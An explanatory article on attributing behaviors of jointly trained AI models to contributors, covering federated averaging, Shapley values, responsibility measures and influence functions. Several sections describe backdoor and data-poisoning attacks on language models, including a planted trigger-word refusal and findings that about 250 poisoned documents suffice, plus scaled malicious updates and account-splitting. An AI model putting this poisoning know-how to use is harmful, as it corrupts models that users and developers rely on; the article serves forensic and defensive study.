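# Tracing a learned behavior in a jointly trained model to the contributor responsible

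## What does it mean to trace a model's behavior to a contributor?

When several parties train an artificial intelligence (AI) model together, tracing a learned behavior to a contributor means finding out which party supplied whatever caused the behavior. A contributor is any party that supplies training data, changes to the model, or a separately trained component. The coordinator is the party that runs the joint training and combines what the contributors supply.

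*ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Several hospitals train one language model to help doctors diagnose patients from descriptions of their symptoms, without showing each other their records. A doctor asks the model about treatments for migraine, and it refuses to answer. Something in one hospital's training data probably caused the refusal, but the doctor has only the shared model, which has no labels showing which hospital shaped which part of it.

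### Parameters, loss, gradients and training steps

A neural network is a large formula whose output depends on its input and on adjustable numbers called parameters. A modern language model has billions of parameters. Its input is text, and its output is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

The loss measures how badly the model's output fits a training example. The usual choice, cross-entropy loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.9 gives 0.11.

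The gradient has one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. A training step moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction:

new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient entry

If a parameter is 2.0, its gradient entry is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the step changes the parameter to 1.95. Training repeats this step many thousands of times on different batches of examples.

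The parameters store only the running total of all these steps, which is the main reason tracing is difficult. The steps also depend on one another, because each gradient is computed from a model that all the earlier steps have changed. One party's early data can therefore change how another party's later data affect the model.

### Four ways to train a model jointly

In the simplest arrangement, contributors pool their data and one coordinator trains a model on all of it. OpenFold3, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and the molecules bound to them, began this way. Its main source was the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures submitted by laboratories around the world. The archive now holds more than 240,000 structures, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium, which develops the model, released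 the training datasets, so outsiders can inspect them and retrain the model. Language model developers sometimes go further. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run on 18 trillion tokens whose code, experiments and training logs are all public.

In federated learning, each contributor trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the resulting change to the parameters, called an update. Five drug companies (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) used this method to train the public model OpenFold3 further on confidential structures that none of them would show to a competitor. The software company Apheris coordinated the training. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* reports that each company sent an update of roughly 2 gigabytes after every ten training steps, and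 that the next round could not start until all five had arrived. Together, the companies had 20,167 private structures. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports that the share of high-quality interface predictions rose from 35.6% to 52.1% on 1,056 structures kept out of training. Four companies have since agreed to train a second model together to predict how tightly small molecules bind to proteins.

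Decentralized training over the internet usually pools computing power, and the data are often public. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a run that anyone with enough hardware could join. At least 70 participants trained a 72-billion-parameter language model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, most of them public web text. In each round, an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates, and a validator accepted an average of 16.9. The validator scores updates by how much they lower the loss on small samples of data. It also compares an update's effect on the data assigned to that participant with its effect on other data, and gives a negative score if the other data benefit more. This is a sensible guard against copying, but it is weaker as evidence of what a participant trained on, since someone could train on the assigned text and add a little other data.

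*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) split up the model as well as the work. It cut an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven consecutive stages, and each contributor's machine held just one. Each batch of text passed through one machine per stage, so up to seven parties processed it. Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards, and there were 669 arrivals and 607 departures. In such a run, it is not obvious what "the contribution of party X" would refer to beyond some share of the work on some layers for some hours.

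Finally, contributors can train separate models and merge them. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), each data owner starts from the same public 7-billion-parameter model and trains it for another 50 billion tokens on its own data. The coordinator then combines the results into one 37-billion-parameter model with eight "experts", four of which are active at a time. Each owner's part remains a separate expert, so someone can later remove it and see what changes. The experiment simulated the seven private collections. Other merging methods average the models' parameters, which blends the contributions much as federated learning does.

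### One round of federated averaging

Federated averaging is the textbook rule for combining updates, and the arithmetic shows why the result is hard to take apart. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, lay out a round in this way. The coordinator sends the current parameters, w(t), to the contributors. Contributor i trains on its own data, arrives at slightly different parameters, and sends back the difference, update_i. The coordinator adds a weighted average of the differences to the old model:

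w(t+1) = w(t) + p_1 × update_1 + p_2 × update_2 + … + p_n × update_n

The weight p_i is normally contributor i's share of all the training examples, so the weights add up to 1. Jia and colleagues also allow other ways of combining updates and an extra learning rate in front of the sum, which is set to 1 here. Gill and colleagues write the same rule as a weighted average of the contributors' complete models, which is equivalent because the weights add up to 1.

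Take a model with a single parameter, now at 1.0, and two contributors. A has 300 examples and B has 100, so their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. After the round the parameter is at 1.1. Any of these histories would put it there:

| A's update | B's update | 0.75 × A | 0.25 × B | Change in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | −0.8 | +0.300 | −0.200 | +0.1 |
| −0.2 | +1.0 | −0.150 | +0.250 | +0.1 |
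| +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.075 | +0.025 | +0.1 |

Suppose a higher value of this parameter makes the model more likely to refuse medical questions. In the top row, A pushed the model toward refusing and B pushed against it. The middle row reverses their roles, and in the bottom row both pushed the same way. The new model is identical in all three cases, so nobody can tell which one happened by studying the model.

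A bigger model does not help, because each extra parameter adds one known total and two unknown terms. Extra rounds make the problem harder for anyone who has only the starting and final models, because the difference between those two is a sum over all the rounds as well as all the contributors.

Contributors know a little more than an outsider. If A knows the weights and remembers sending +0.4, it can subtract its weighted contribution of 0.3 from the total of 0.1, then divide the remaining −0.2 by B's weight to find that B sent −0.8. With five companies, the same subtraction gives each one only the combined effect of the other four. The coordinator normally receives every update separately and can keep them, unless the parties use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum to the coordinator.

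### Turning a behavior into a number

To trace a model's behavior to a contributor, the parties need a quantity that training changed, so they can ask how much of the change each contributor accounts for. A
description like "the model misbehaves" is too vague to trace.

The natural quantity for tracing one bad output is the model's loss on that output, computed as if the bad answer were correct. A low loss means that the model readily gives the bad answer. If the starting model gave that answer a probability of 0.001 and the final model gives it 0.9, the loss fell from 6.9 to 0.1, and tracing means dividing that fall of 6.8 among the contributors. Jia and colleagues define the problem this way for models that classify inputs. A language model produces its answer token by token, so the loss for a whole response is the sum of the losses for its tokens.

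A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. The migraine refusal was a backdoor that Gill and colleagues had planted in one hospital's data, and a nonsense word in the doctor's question triggered it. Measuring a backdoor requires both how often the behavior occurs with the trigger and how often it occurs without it, because a model that refuses everything would also refuse when the trigger is present.

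A disposition, such as flattery or a readiness to help with harmful requests, shows across many inputs and may be hard to see in any one of them. To measure it, a human or automated grader scores the model's responses to a fixed set of prompts, and the scores are averaged. If the jointly trained model averages 0.31 on a flattery scale from 0 to 1, and the starting model averaged 0.12, then joint training raised the score by 0.19. Different prompts or a stricter grader would give a different figure, so parties who distrust one another should agree on both before they try to trace the behavior to a contributor.

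It is easy to forget to compare the jointly trained model with the starting model. Language models have already learned a great deal before joint training, and Gill and colleagues point out that a response may come from that earlier knowledge rather than from any contributor. They planted backdoors partly because the original model would never have given the planted responses, so the origin of those responses was known, which is rarely as clear in real complaints.

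### Contained, caused, at fault

"Hospital 3 is responsible for the refusals" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them often gets taken as evidence for another.

Tracing a model's refusals to hospital 3 can mean that the hospital's training records contain refusals, which anyone with access to the records can check by searching them. It can also mean that hospital 3's contribution caused the behavior, so the finished model would refuse less often, or not at all, if the hospital had stayed out. Or it can mean that hospital 3 is at fault, because it planted the text or failed to make checks that it owed to the other contributors.

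A contributor can hold the data that teaches a behavior without being necessary for the model to learn it. If hospital 3 and another hospital both have the refusal text in their records, either one might have been enough to teach it to the model. In that case, removing hospital 3 alone would change nothing. The size of a contributor's effect also need not match the amount of relevant data it holds. In an attack that Jia and colleagues describe, a malicious contributor multiplies its update by a chosen factor before sending it, so counting its bad examples would underestimate their effect.

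Fault is even harder to establish from a model's parameters. Gill and colleagues list several ways a hospital could send corrupted data, including leftover placeholder text, a broken data pipeline and deliberate manipulation. An outsider may also have broken into an honest contributor's systems, a case that Jia and colleagues include in their definition of a malicious participant. In open internet runs, it can also be unclear who is behind an account. Lidin and colleagues counted participants by their blockchain identifiers, which can change owners during a run. Even a perfect causal finding would then identify only an account, and someone would still have to show who controlled it at the time.

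### Who holds the evidence

Four kinds of evidence matter most, and they support different claims. Raw data can establish what a contribution contained. Individual updates and the intermediate models saved during training let an investigator estimate how each contributor changed the model in each round. The method of Jia and colleagues requires a coordinator that stored both. The final model alone is enough to confirm that the behavior exists, but seldom enough to establish anything more. Establishing fault requires evidence from outside the training process, such as contracts, access logs and testimony.

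The form of joint training largely determines what information each party has. Apheris describes its aggregation as privacy-preserving, a term that can apply whether or not the coordinator can read each company's update. That detail would matter more to someone investigating a bad prediction than the size of the model. In the open run of Lidin and colleagues, participants uploaded their updates to storage that all the others could read. They compressed the updates heavily, keeping only 64 of every 4,096 values in each upload and carrying part of the remainder over to later rounds.

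| Form of joint training | Raw data | Individual updates | Intermediate models | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | Coordinator; the public if released | None per contributor; coordinator can recompute gradients for any example | Coordinator, if saved | Coordinator; others if released |
| Federated learning | Each contributor, its own only | Sender; coordinator unless secure aggregation hides them | Coordinator and contributors, if saved | Coordinator and contributors, as agreed |
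| Decentralized, whole model at each contributor | Public, but only the contributor knows what it really used | All participants, compressed, for as long as storage lasts | All participants, if saved; the public if released | All participants; the public if released |
| Decentralized, one stage at each contributor | Public | Partial: each machine computes changes for its own stage | Organizer's checkpoint service | No contributor has all of it |
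| Merging with separate experts | Each owner, its own only | Coordinator receives each owner's whole component | Each owner, for its own component | Coordinator; components remain separable |

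## When does a contribution count as the cause of a behavior?

Even a coordinator that had kept every dataset, update and intermediate model would need a rule for deciding whose contribution caused a behavior. Under the everyday rule, a party caused the behavior if it would not have appeared without that party's participation. This works well when one party holds all the bad data, but gives odd results when two parties hold it. Researchers have proposed alternatives, but their results differ from those of the everyday rule and from one another.

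All of these rules compare models trained with different groups of contributors. In a model trained only on the contributions of group S, the strength of the behavior is v(S), which ranges from 0 to 1. Two contributors, A and B, give four values: v(A and B) for the model they actually trained together, v(A) and v(B) for the models each would have produced alone, and v(nobody) for the starting model.

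### Three definitions

The leave-one-out effect turns the everyday rule into a subtraction:

leave-one-out effect of i = v(everyone) − v(everyone except i)

*Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) discusses the Shapley value as a way of paying people fairly for their data, so its value function v is a model's accuracy. Anyone tracing a bad behavior can use a refusal rate instead. A negative Shapley value then means that the contributor reduced the behavior.

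Retraining a large model once per contributor usually takes too much compute, so investigators often rely on estimates such as influence functions. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) stresses that choosing what quantity to estimate is separate from choosing how to estimate it. When two methods give different results for hospital 3, they may be estimating different quantities.

Ghorbani and Zou prefer the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of cooperation among the players. For n contributors it is

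Shapley value of i = (1/n) × the sum, over every group S without i, of [v(S plus i) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

Here |S| is the number of contributors in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of that size that leave out i. If the contributors join one at a time, the formula gives the change in the behavior when i joins, averaged over all possible orders.

Ghorbani and Zou justify the formula with three conditions. A contributor that makes no difference to any group gets zero, two contributors that make the same difference to every group get equal values, and when the score is a sum of separate scores, a contributor's value is the sum of its values under each. The usual fourth condition is that the contributors' values sum to the whole change, v(everyone) − v(nobody). *Data Banzhaf* (2022) notes that only the Shapley value satisfies all four. Without the fourth, a family of measures called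 semivalues remains, and someone has to choose among them.

The players can be whole institutions. Ghorbani and Zou valued the data of 22 British health centers for predicting cancer, and for colon cancer the Nottingham center got a clearly negative value. They attribute this to age, because older people elsewhere were more likely to receive the diagnosis, while Nottingham's data showed no significant age difference. The center could have received this value without doing anything wrong. The exact calculation would require training about 4.2 million models, one for each possible group of centers, so they sampled random orders and stopped each one once further data made little difference.

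Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from an election instead. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote was decisive, yet the votes surely caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern count the smallest number of other changes, k, that would make the vote in question decisive:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch sides before a given voter's switch would change the result, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters has responsibility 1. Anything that cannot become decisive through such changes has responsibility 0. In joint training, the equivalent of switching votes is removing other parties' contributions.

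### How many bad documents it takes

A backdoor experiment provides a realistic case for comparing these definitions. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, planted a backdoor that makes a language model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, examines how many bad documents this takes as models and datasets grow.

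They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 bad documents at random through the training text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of text. They ran each of the 24 configurations with three random seeds, which are numbers that fix the chance elements of training, for a total of 72 models. They measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

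With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The attack worked on the largest models even though they were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well a given number of bad ones worked.

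A contributor's share of the data is therefore a poor guide to its causal role. A party that supplied two millionths of the text could have caused this backdoor alone. But the figure of 250 may not apply to federated learning, because Souly and colleagues trained each model on a single dataset, whereas a coordinator that averages updates also gives each contributor a weight.

### 300 documents each, or 150 each

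Suppose a behavior appears fully once a model has been trained on 250 bad documents, and not at all before. Contributors A and B hold 300 such documents each in one case and 150 each in another.

| For each contributor | A and B hold 300 each | A and B hold 150 each |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior with that contributor alone | 1 | 0 |
| Behavior with both | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
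| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |

If A and B contribute 300 documents each, removing A leaves B's 300, which are enough to produce the behavior, so A's leave-one-out effect is 0. A's Shapley value is 1/2, the average of its full effect when it joins first and its zero effect when it joins second. Its responsibility is also 1/2, because A becomes decisive only after B is removed. If they contribute 150 each, removing either one ends the behavior. A now has no effect when it joins first and the full effect when it joins second, so its Shapley value is still 1/2.

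Philosophers call the case with 300 each overdetermination, because either cause would have been enough without the other. An investigator who removed one contributor at a time would clear both, although the behavior plainly came from their documents. With 150 each, the two leave-one-out effects are 1 each and add up to 2, but the total change is only 1. An effect of 1 for A therefore cannot mean that A caused all of the behavior and B none.

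Leave-one-out also did poorly when Ghorbani and Zou tried to find mislabeled training examples by inspecting the lowest-valued ones first. Ranking by Shapley value found the errors soonest for all three models, while ranking by leave-one-out was about as good as random inspection for two of them. This may be partly because other examples in a large dataset can often substitute for the one left out.

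The Shapley value has a different weakness. It is the same in both columns, although a coordinator who wants to repair the model must remove both parties in one case and only one in the other. The missing information is in the interaction between the contributors:

interaction = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(nobody)

This is −1 when each contributor supplies 300 documents, because the contributions can replace one another, and +1 when each supplies 150, because all of them are needed. The degree of responsibility does distinguish the two cases, but it is not a share, so it cannot be used to divide a bill.

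Both problems occur at once if three contributors, A, B and C, hold 150 documents each. None has enough documents to produce the behavior alone, and removing any one contributor's documents doesn't end it. Each contributor has a leave-one-out effect of 0, a Shapley value of 1/3 and a responsibility of 1/2.

Real thresholds are less sharp than this. Souly and colleagues tested no number of bad examples between 100 and 250, so the turning point for their backdoor could lie anywhere in that range. In a separate experiment, they packed the bad examples into fewer training batches and needed more examples, possibly because the model took fewer training steps on bad data.

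Suppose instead that the model misbehaves 5% of the time after 150 bad documents, 90% after 300 and 98% after 600. If A and B contribute 300 each, A's leave-one-out effect is 8 percentage points and its Shapley value is 49. If they contribute 150 each, the figures are 85 and 45. The degree of responsibility requires a yes-or-no outcome, so the parties have to choose a cutoff for how often the model must misbehave. With a cutoff of 50%, A's responsibility when each contributes 300 documents is 1/2, as before. With a cutoff of 95%, it rises to 1, because reaching the cutoff takes both A's and B's documents.

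### Size, copies and order

If the threshold is again a sharp 250, and A holds 240 bad documents while B holds 10, removing either party ends the behavior. Both therefore have a leave-one-out effect of 1, a Shapley value of 1/2 and a responsibility of 1. None of the three measures reflects that A supplied 24 times as many bad documents as B.

In a similar case from Chockler and Halpern, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch that can bear only 999, and another dumps 100. They put each person's responsibility at 1/2, but their own definition gives 1, since removing either load would have saved the porch. They also suggest weighting each party by size, but that makes no difference here because removing either party's contribution is enough by itself to change the outcome. Treating each document as a player does distinguish the two contributors. All 250 documents are then necessary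 and each has a Shapley value of 1/250, so A's documents total 0.96 and B's total 0.04.

The choice of unit can also give responsibility to a contributor that would otherwise have none. Halpern's later paper, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), considers two voters who control blocks of 8 and 3 votes and both back the winner. If neither block can be split, the voter with 3 votes has no responsibility. If the voter with 8 could have split them 4–4, the voter with 3 could have been decisive and has a responsibility of 1/2.

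The same thing happens if A holds 300 bad documents and B holds one. Removing A's whole contribution never makes B decisive. But if A could have supplied 249 documents, B's would have been the 250th, so B's responsibility is 1/2. One remedy Halpern mentions is to count how many of the possible changes make a party decisive. The count is three out of eight for the smaller voter and one out of 300 for B, which seems a much fairer description of B's responsibility.

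Copying is a particular problem for the Shapley value. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) argues that a data packager who duplicates other people's work gains a share of its value without adding any information. When the data is harmful, copying reduces the original source's share of the blame. If A writes 300 bad documents and nine other contributors innocently collect copies, A's Shapley value falls from 1 to 1/10. The asymmetric version accounts for which data derive from which, but someone first has to establish who copied whom.

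A dishonest party can also split its contribution across several accounts. Suppose one operator runs ten accounts in an open training run and submits 60 bad documents through each. Every account has a leave-one-out effect of 0, a Shapley value of 1/10 and a responsibility of 1/6. Treated as one contributor, the operator scores 1 on all three. In an open run like that of Lidin and colleagues, an investigator would have to find out which accounts belong to the same operator before relying on these numbers.

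Timing also affects which contribution counts as the cause. In a standard philosophical example that both papers use, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, but most people would say that Suzy broke it. Halpern points out that a causal model can support this judgment only if it includes some fact that depends on whose rock did the damage, just as the side where a bullet entered can show who fired it.

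Models saved during joint training can help show which contributor caused a behavior. If A's 300 documents came in the early rounds and B's in the late ones, a saved model that already misbehaved before B's documents arrived is evidence that A was the cause. This evidence is limited because a backdoor can fade with further training. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the success rate of one backdoor slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the bad data. B's documents might therefore have sustained a behavior that would otherwise have disappeared.

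### When no single removal changes the output

In August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT published a study of image generators in *Nature Communications*. They treat an image as traceable to a piece of training data only if removing that piece would change the image. They found that images from generators trained on large datasets often can't be traced to any piece of data.

WebWire's *When AI art has no author*, a copy of the university's press release, describes how the researchers avoided retraining. They built each generator as an ensemble of many small components, each trained on a different part of the data. To see what the generator would have produced without a certain image, they switched off every component trained on it, which gives an exact result for the ensemble.

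Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on datasets of 256 to more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. For each generated image, they compared all the versions that result from removing different pieces of the training data, and measured how far the most different version was from the original. This distance, which they call the counterfactual radius, shrank as the datasets grew. It followed an inverse power law, so each doubling of the data reduced it by the same proportion. With large datasets, they could often remove any single image, all of one artist's work or every photograph of one person without changing the output.

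The unusual design might have caused the pattern, so they also trained 1,282 separate models from scratch at a small scale and saw the same decline. The decline also persisted when they kept the removed fraction of the data constant. This check matters most for joint training, where a contributor may hold a fifth of the data no matter how large the total becomes.

Dai argues that a piece of data did not affect an output if removing it leaves the output unchanged. This is the leave-one-out definition, and the case of 300 documents each is a counterexample, because removing either contribution changes nothing even though the two together produced the whole behavior. Similarly, a generator trained on no portraits could not draw one. Dai's experiments show that no single image or artist was necessary, but a Shapley value would still give each of many sources a small share.

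In the backdoor experiments, by contrast, 250 documents had the same effect in a model that read 20 times as much clean text. A large collection contains many interchangeable portraits, but nothing in the clean text taught a model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The decay that Dai and Gifford measured therefore probably depends on how many other sources supply equivalent material, and not on size alone. If so, a peculiar behavior from a single source should remain traceable in a very large model, but a common one such as flattery may not.

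### The same data with another random seed

So far v(S) has been a single number, but two training runs on the same data with different seeds end with different models. The seed determines the order of the examples and, in training from scratch, the starting parameters. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the result of training as a distribution over possible runs. A contributor's leave-one-out effect is then the difference between the distributions with and without that contributor's data.

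Comparing only their averages can miss important differences. Suppose that with hospital 3, every run yields a model that refuses 10% of questions, and that without it, nine runs in ten yield a model that never refuses and the tenth yields one that always refuses. The average refusal rate is 10% either way, but doctors would not consider these outcomes equivalent. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder version of this in a small regression problem. Removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another barely shifted the average but made the predictions far more uncertain.

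Chance also affects the estimates. *f-INE* (2025) reports that the scores from three widely used attribution methods varied considerably when only the order of the training data changed. It proposes measuring an example's influence by how easily a statistical test can distinguish the results of training with and without it.

Earlier researchers found that influence functions predict the outcome of leave-one-out retraining poorly, and some concluded that influence functions do not work. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of results across training runs so little that it takes many runs to see the change.

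Suppose a model's score on a flattery scale varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02. If removing a contributor lowers the average score by 0.10, comparing one run with the contributor to one without will usually reveal the effect. If removing the contributor lowers the average by only 0.01, it takes about 32 runs of each kind before the difference is twice its standard error. Few parties could pay for 64 training runs of a large model to settle a dispute.

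An average over seeds measures how much a hospital's data tend to raise refusals under this training procedure. But the doctor who cannot get an answer about migraine is using one particular model, and the run that produced it may have been unusual. Reusing that run's seed is of limited help, because removing a contributor changes the batches, and the two runs soon diverge for reasons that have little to do with the content of the data.

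### What takes the removed party's place

"Without hospital 3" can mean more than one thing. In one of the histories from the earlier example of federated averaging, A sent +0.4 with weight 0.75, B sent −0.8 with weight 0.25, and the parameter rose by 0.1. If B had stayed out and the coordinator had given A all the weight, the parameter would have risen by 0.4. If the coordinator had kept A's weight at 0.75 and counted B's update as zero, it would have risen by 0.3. B's leave-one-out effect is therefore −0.3 on the first reading and −0.2 on the second, even though no randomness is involved.

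Over many rounds, the other parties' contributions may change as well. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* considers learners whose behavior affects the data they receive later, so that changing one early item alters everything that follows. It recommends counting these later changes as part of the effect. Something similar can happen in joint training. In the run by Lidin and colleagues, a validator accepted only some of the updates in each round, so if one participant had been absent, another's update might have been accepted instead. An investigator who holds all the other updates fixed therefore computes a different effect from one who lets the validator choose again. Parties who expect disputes would do well to agree in advance on which effect counts.

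### Behaviors that come only from a combination

With 150 documents each, A and B contribute the same kind of material. Contributors can also produce a behavior together by supplying different kinds. Suppose that hospital A's records teach the model that a certain code word marks a patient who is suing the hospital, and hospital B's records contain refusals to discuss patients involved in lawsuits. A model trained on both might refuse whenever the code word appears. The leave-one-out effects, Shapley values and degrees of responsibility are the same as with 150 documents each. Each hospital's contribution caused the behavior, although a search of either hospital's records would find no refusals containing the code word.

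In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models with and without all the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or fact, to verify that the models learned it from those sentences. The design works only for properties that models learn from specific examples. They call this an idealization, because a model can also acquire a property by generalizing from other things it has learned.

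The evidence reviewed is mixed on whether models can learn a behavior from indirect examples. Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training text, and their models still learned the construction from related constructions. Oba and colleagues inserted invented words into training text and found that models learned from direct examples but failed to generalize from indirect ones. It is still unknown how often the behaviors people complain about arise from combinations of contributions, and removing one contributor at a time cannot answer that question.

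Combinations also widen the gap between causing a behavior and being at fault for it. Chockler and Halpern measure fault separately as the degree of blame, which is the responsibility a party should have expected to bear given what it knew, or ought to have known, before it acted. Suppose A knew that it held 150 bad documents and thought there was a 20% chance that B also held 150 and an 80% chance that B held none. If B did hold 150, A's responsibility for the behavior is 1, but its degree of blame is 0.2.

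## How can a behavior be traced to training data without retraining?

The leave-one-out effect and the Shapley value both compare the finished model with others that would still have to be trained. For the five drug companies that trained OpenFold3 further, leave-one-out would take five more training runs and the exact Shapley value 30, not counting repeats with other random seeds. An influence function uses calculus to estimate the leave-one-out effect from the finished model and its training data. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s to study how much a single observation can change a result, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

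One method estimates the effect of removing a training example by working out how the trained parameters would respond to a tiny change in that example's weight, then extrapolating to its removal.

### Deriving the influence function

Let θ (theta) stand for the list of all the model's parameters, and L(z, θ) for the loss on a training example z. The aim of training on n examples is to find the θ with the lowest average loss. Now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε (epsilon), so that the quantity to minimize becomes

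average loss over all n examples + ε × L(z, θ)

Setting ε to 0 gives ordinary training. Each example already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so setting ε to −1/n removes z.

At a minimum the gradient is zero. For any ε, the best parameters θ(ε) must therefore satisfy

G + ε × g = 0

where G is the gradient of the average loss and g is the gradient of the loss on z, both taken at θ(ε). Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to 0, gives

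H × dθ/dε + g = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹g

H is the Hessian, a square matrix with one row and one column per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which one entry of G changes as one parameter changes, so H describes how sharply the average loss curves in every direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, in effect divides by that curvature. As a result, z can move the parameters a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but only a little where it curves sharply, because moving them there would quickly raise the loss on the other examples.

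The last step goes from the parameters to the behavior. Let f(θ) be the number that measures the behavior, such as the loss on a bad answer, and let q be its gradient. By the chain rule, f changes at the rate q · dθ/dε, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Multiplying that rate by −1/n gives the influence estimate:

estimated change in f from removing z = (1/n) × q · H⁻¹g

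If f is the loss on a bad answer, a positive result means that removing z would make the bad answer less likely, so z supported it. The leave-one-out effect defined earlier has the opposite sign, because it subtracts the retrained model's score from the original's.

### A model that is the mean of its data

A model with one parameter, θ, shows how accurate the estimate is. Let the loss on a number x be ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean of the data. The gradient for each example is θ − x, and the curvature is 1 everywhere, so H = 1. Let the behavior be θ, so q = 1.

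For the data 1, 1, 1, 1, 6, the mean is 2. The gradient for the 6 is 2 − 6 = −4, so the influence estimate of how much the mean shifts when the 6 is removed is −4/5 = −0.8. The true shift is −1, because the remaining four ones have a mean of 1.

The estimate has the right sign but only 80% of the right size, because H describes the curvature with all five examples present. After the 6 is removed, only four examples determine the parameter, but the formula still divides by five. With 1,000 examples, the estimate for removing one would be 99.9% of the true shift.

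### When the assumptions fail

The derivation depends on two conditions that neural networks rarely meet. The parameters must be at a true minimum, because otherwise the gradient is not zero and the equation for θ(ε) does not hold. The Hessian must also be invertible. Koh and Liang guarantee both by assuming that the average loss is strictly convex, meaning it curves upward in every direction and has at most one minimum.

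If a model's predictions depend only on the sum of two parameters, a + b, then raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 doesn't change the predictions. The loss is flat in that direction, so dividing by its curvature would mean dividing by zero. Large networks have many flat directions and some in which the loss curves downward. Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum.

The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. In the example of the mean, damping of 0.25 changes the estimate for the 6 from −0.8 to −4/(5 × 1.25) = −0.64. Damping makes the calculation possible, but Sindlinger and colleagues point out that it also moves the result away from the leave-one-out effect that people take it to measure.

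The formula also ignores the order of training. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, consider a model trained first on one dataset and then on another. The influence function treats the final parameters as the best fit to both, although the second stage may have erased part of what the model learned in the first. This omission is serious when one contributor's data came early and another's came late.

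### Why adding up scores understates a large contributor

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) explains that, for a measure such as the loss on one answer, the influence estimate for a group of examples is exactly the sum of the estimates for its members. A contributor's score can therefore be computed by adding its examples' scores, but it may be less accurate than the scores for single examples because removing a contributor is a much bigger change than removing one example.

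If one contributor supplied both sixes in the data 0, 0, 0, 6, 6, removing them changes the mean from 2.4 to 0, a true shift of −2.4. Each six has a gradient of 2.4 − 6 = −3.6 and an influence estimate of −0.72. The two estimates add up to −1.44, only 60% of the true shift.

The shortfall follows a simple rule. If the mean of all n examples is m, and the contributor owns k of them with a mean of c, then

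true shift = k(m − c)/(n − k)

estimated shift = k(m − c)/n

and the estimate is the true shift multiplied by (n − k)/n. In this model, the summed scores capture 99% of the effect of a contributor with 1% of the data, 80% for one with a fifth of the data, and 40% for one with three-fifths. If a contributor with 60% of the data and another with 5% had equal true effects, the larger one's score would be less than half of the smaller one's. An investigator who ranked them by score would blame the wrong party more.

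Koh and colleagues examined the same error in logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss is convex. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups of training examples, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the data. They filled most groups with similar examples so that removing a group would matter. The summed estimates were usually too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss, but they ranked the groups nearly correctly. The ranking was somewhat less accurate in another dataset, where each group contained the examples written by one crowdworker. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence.

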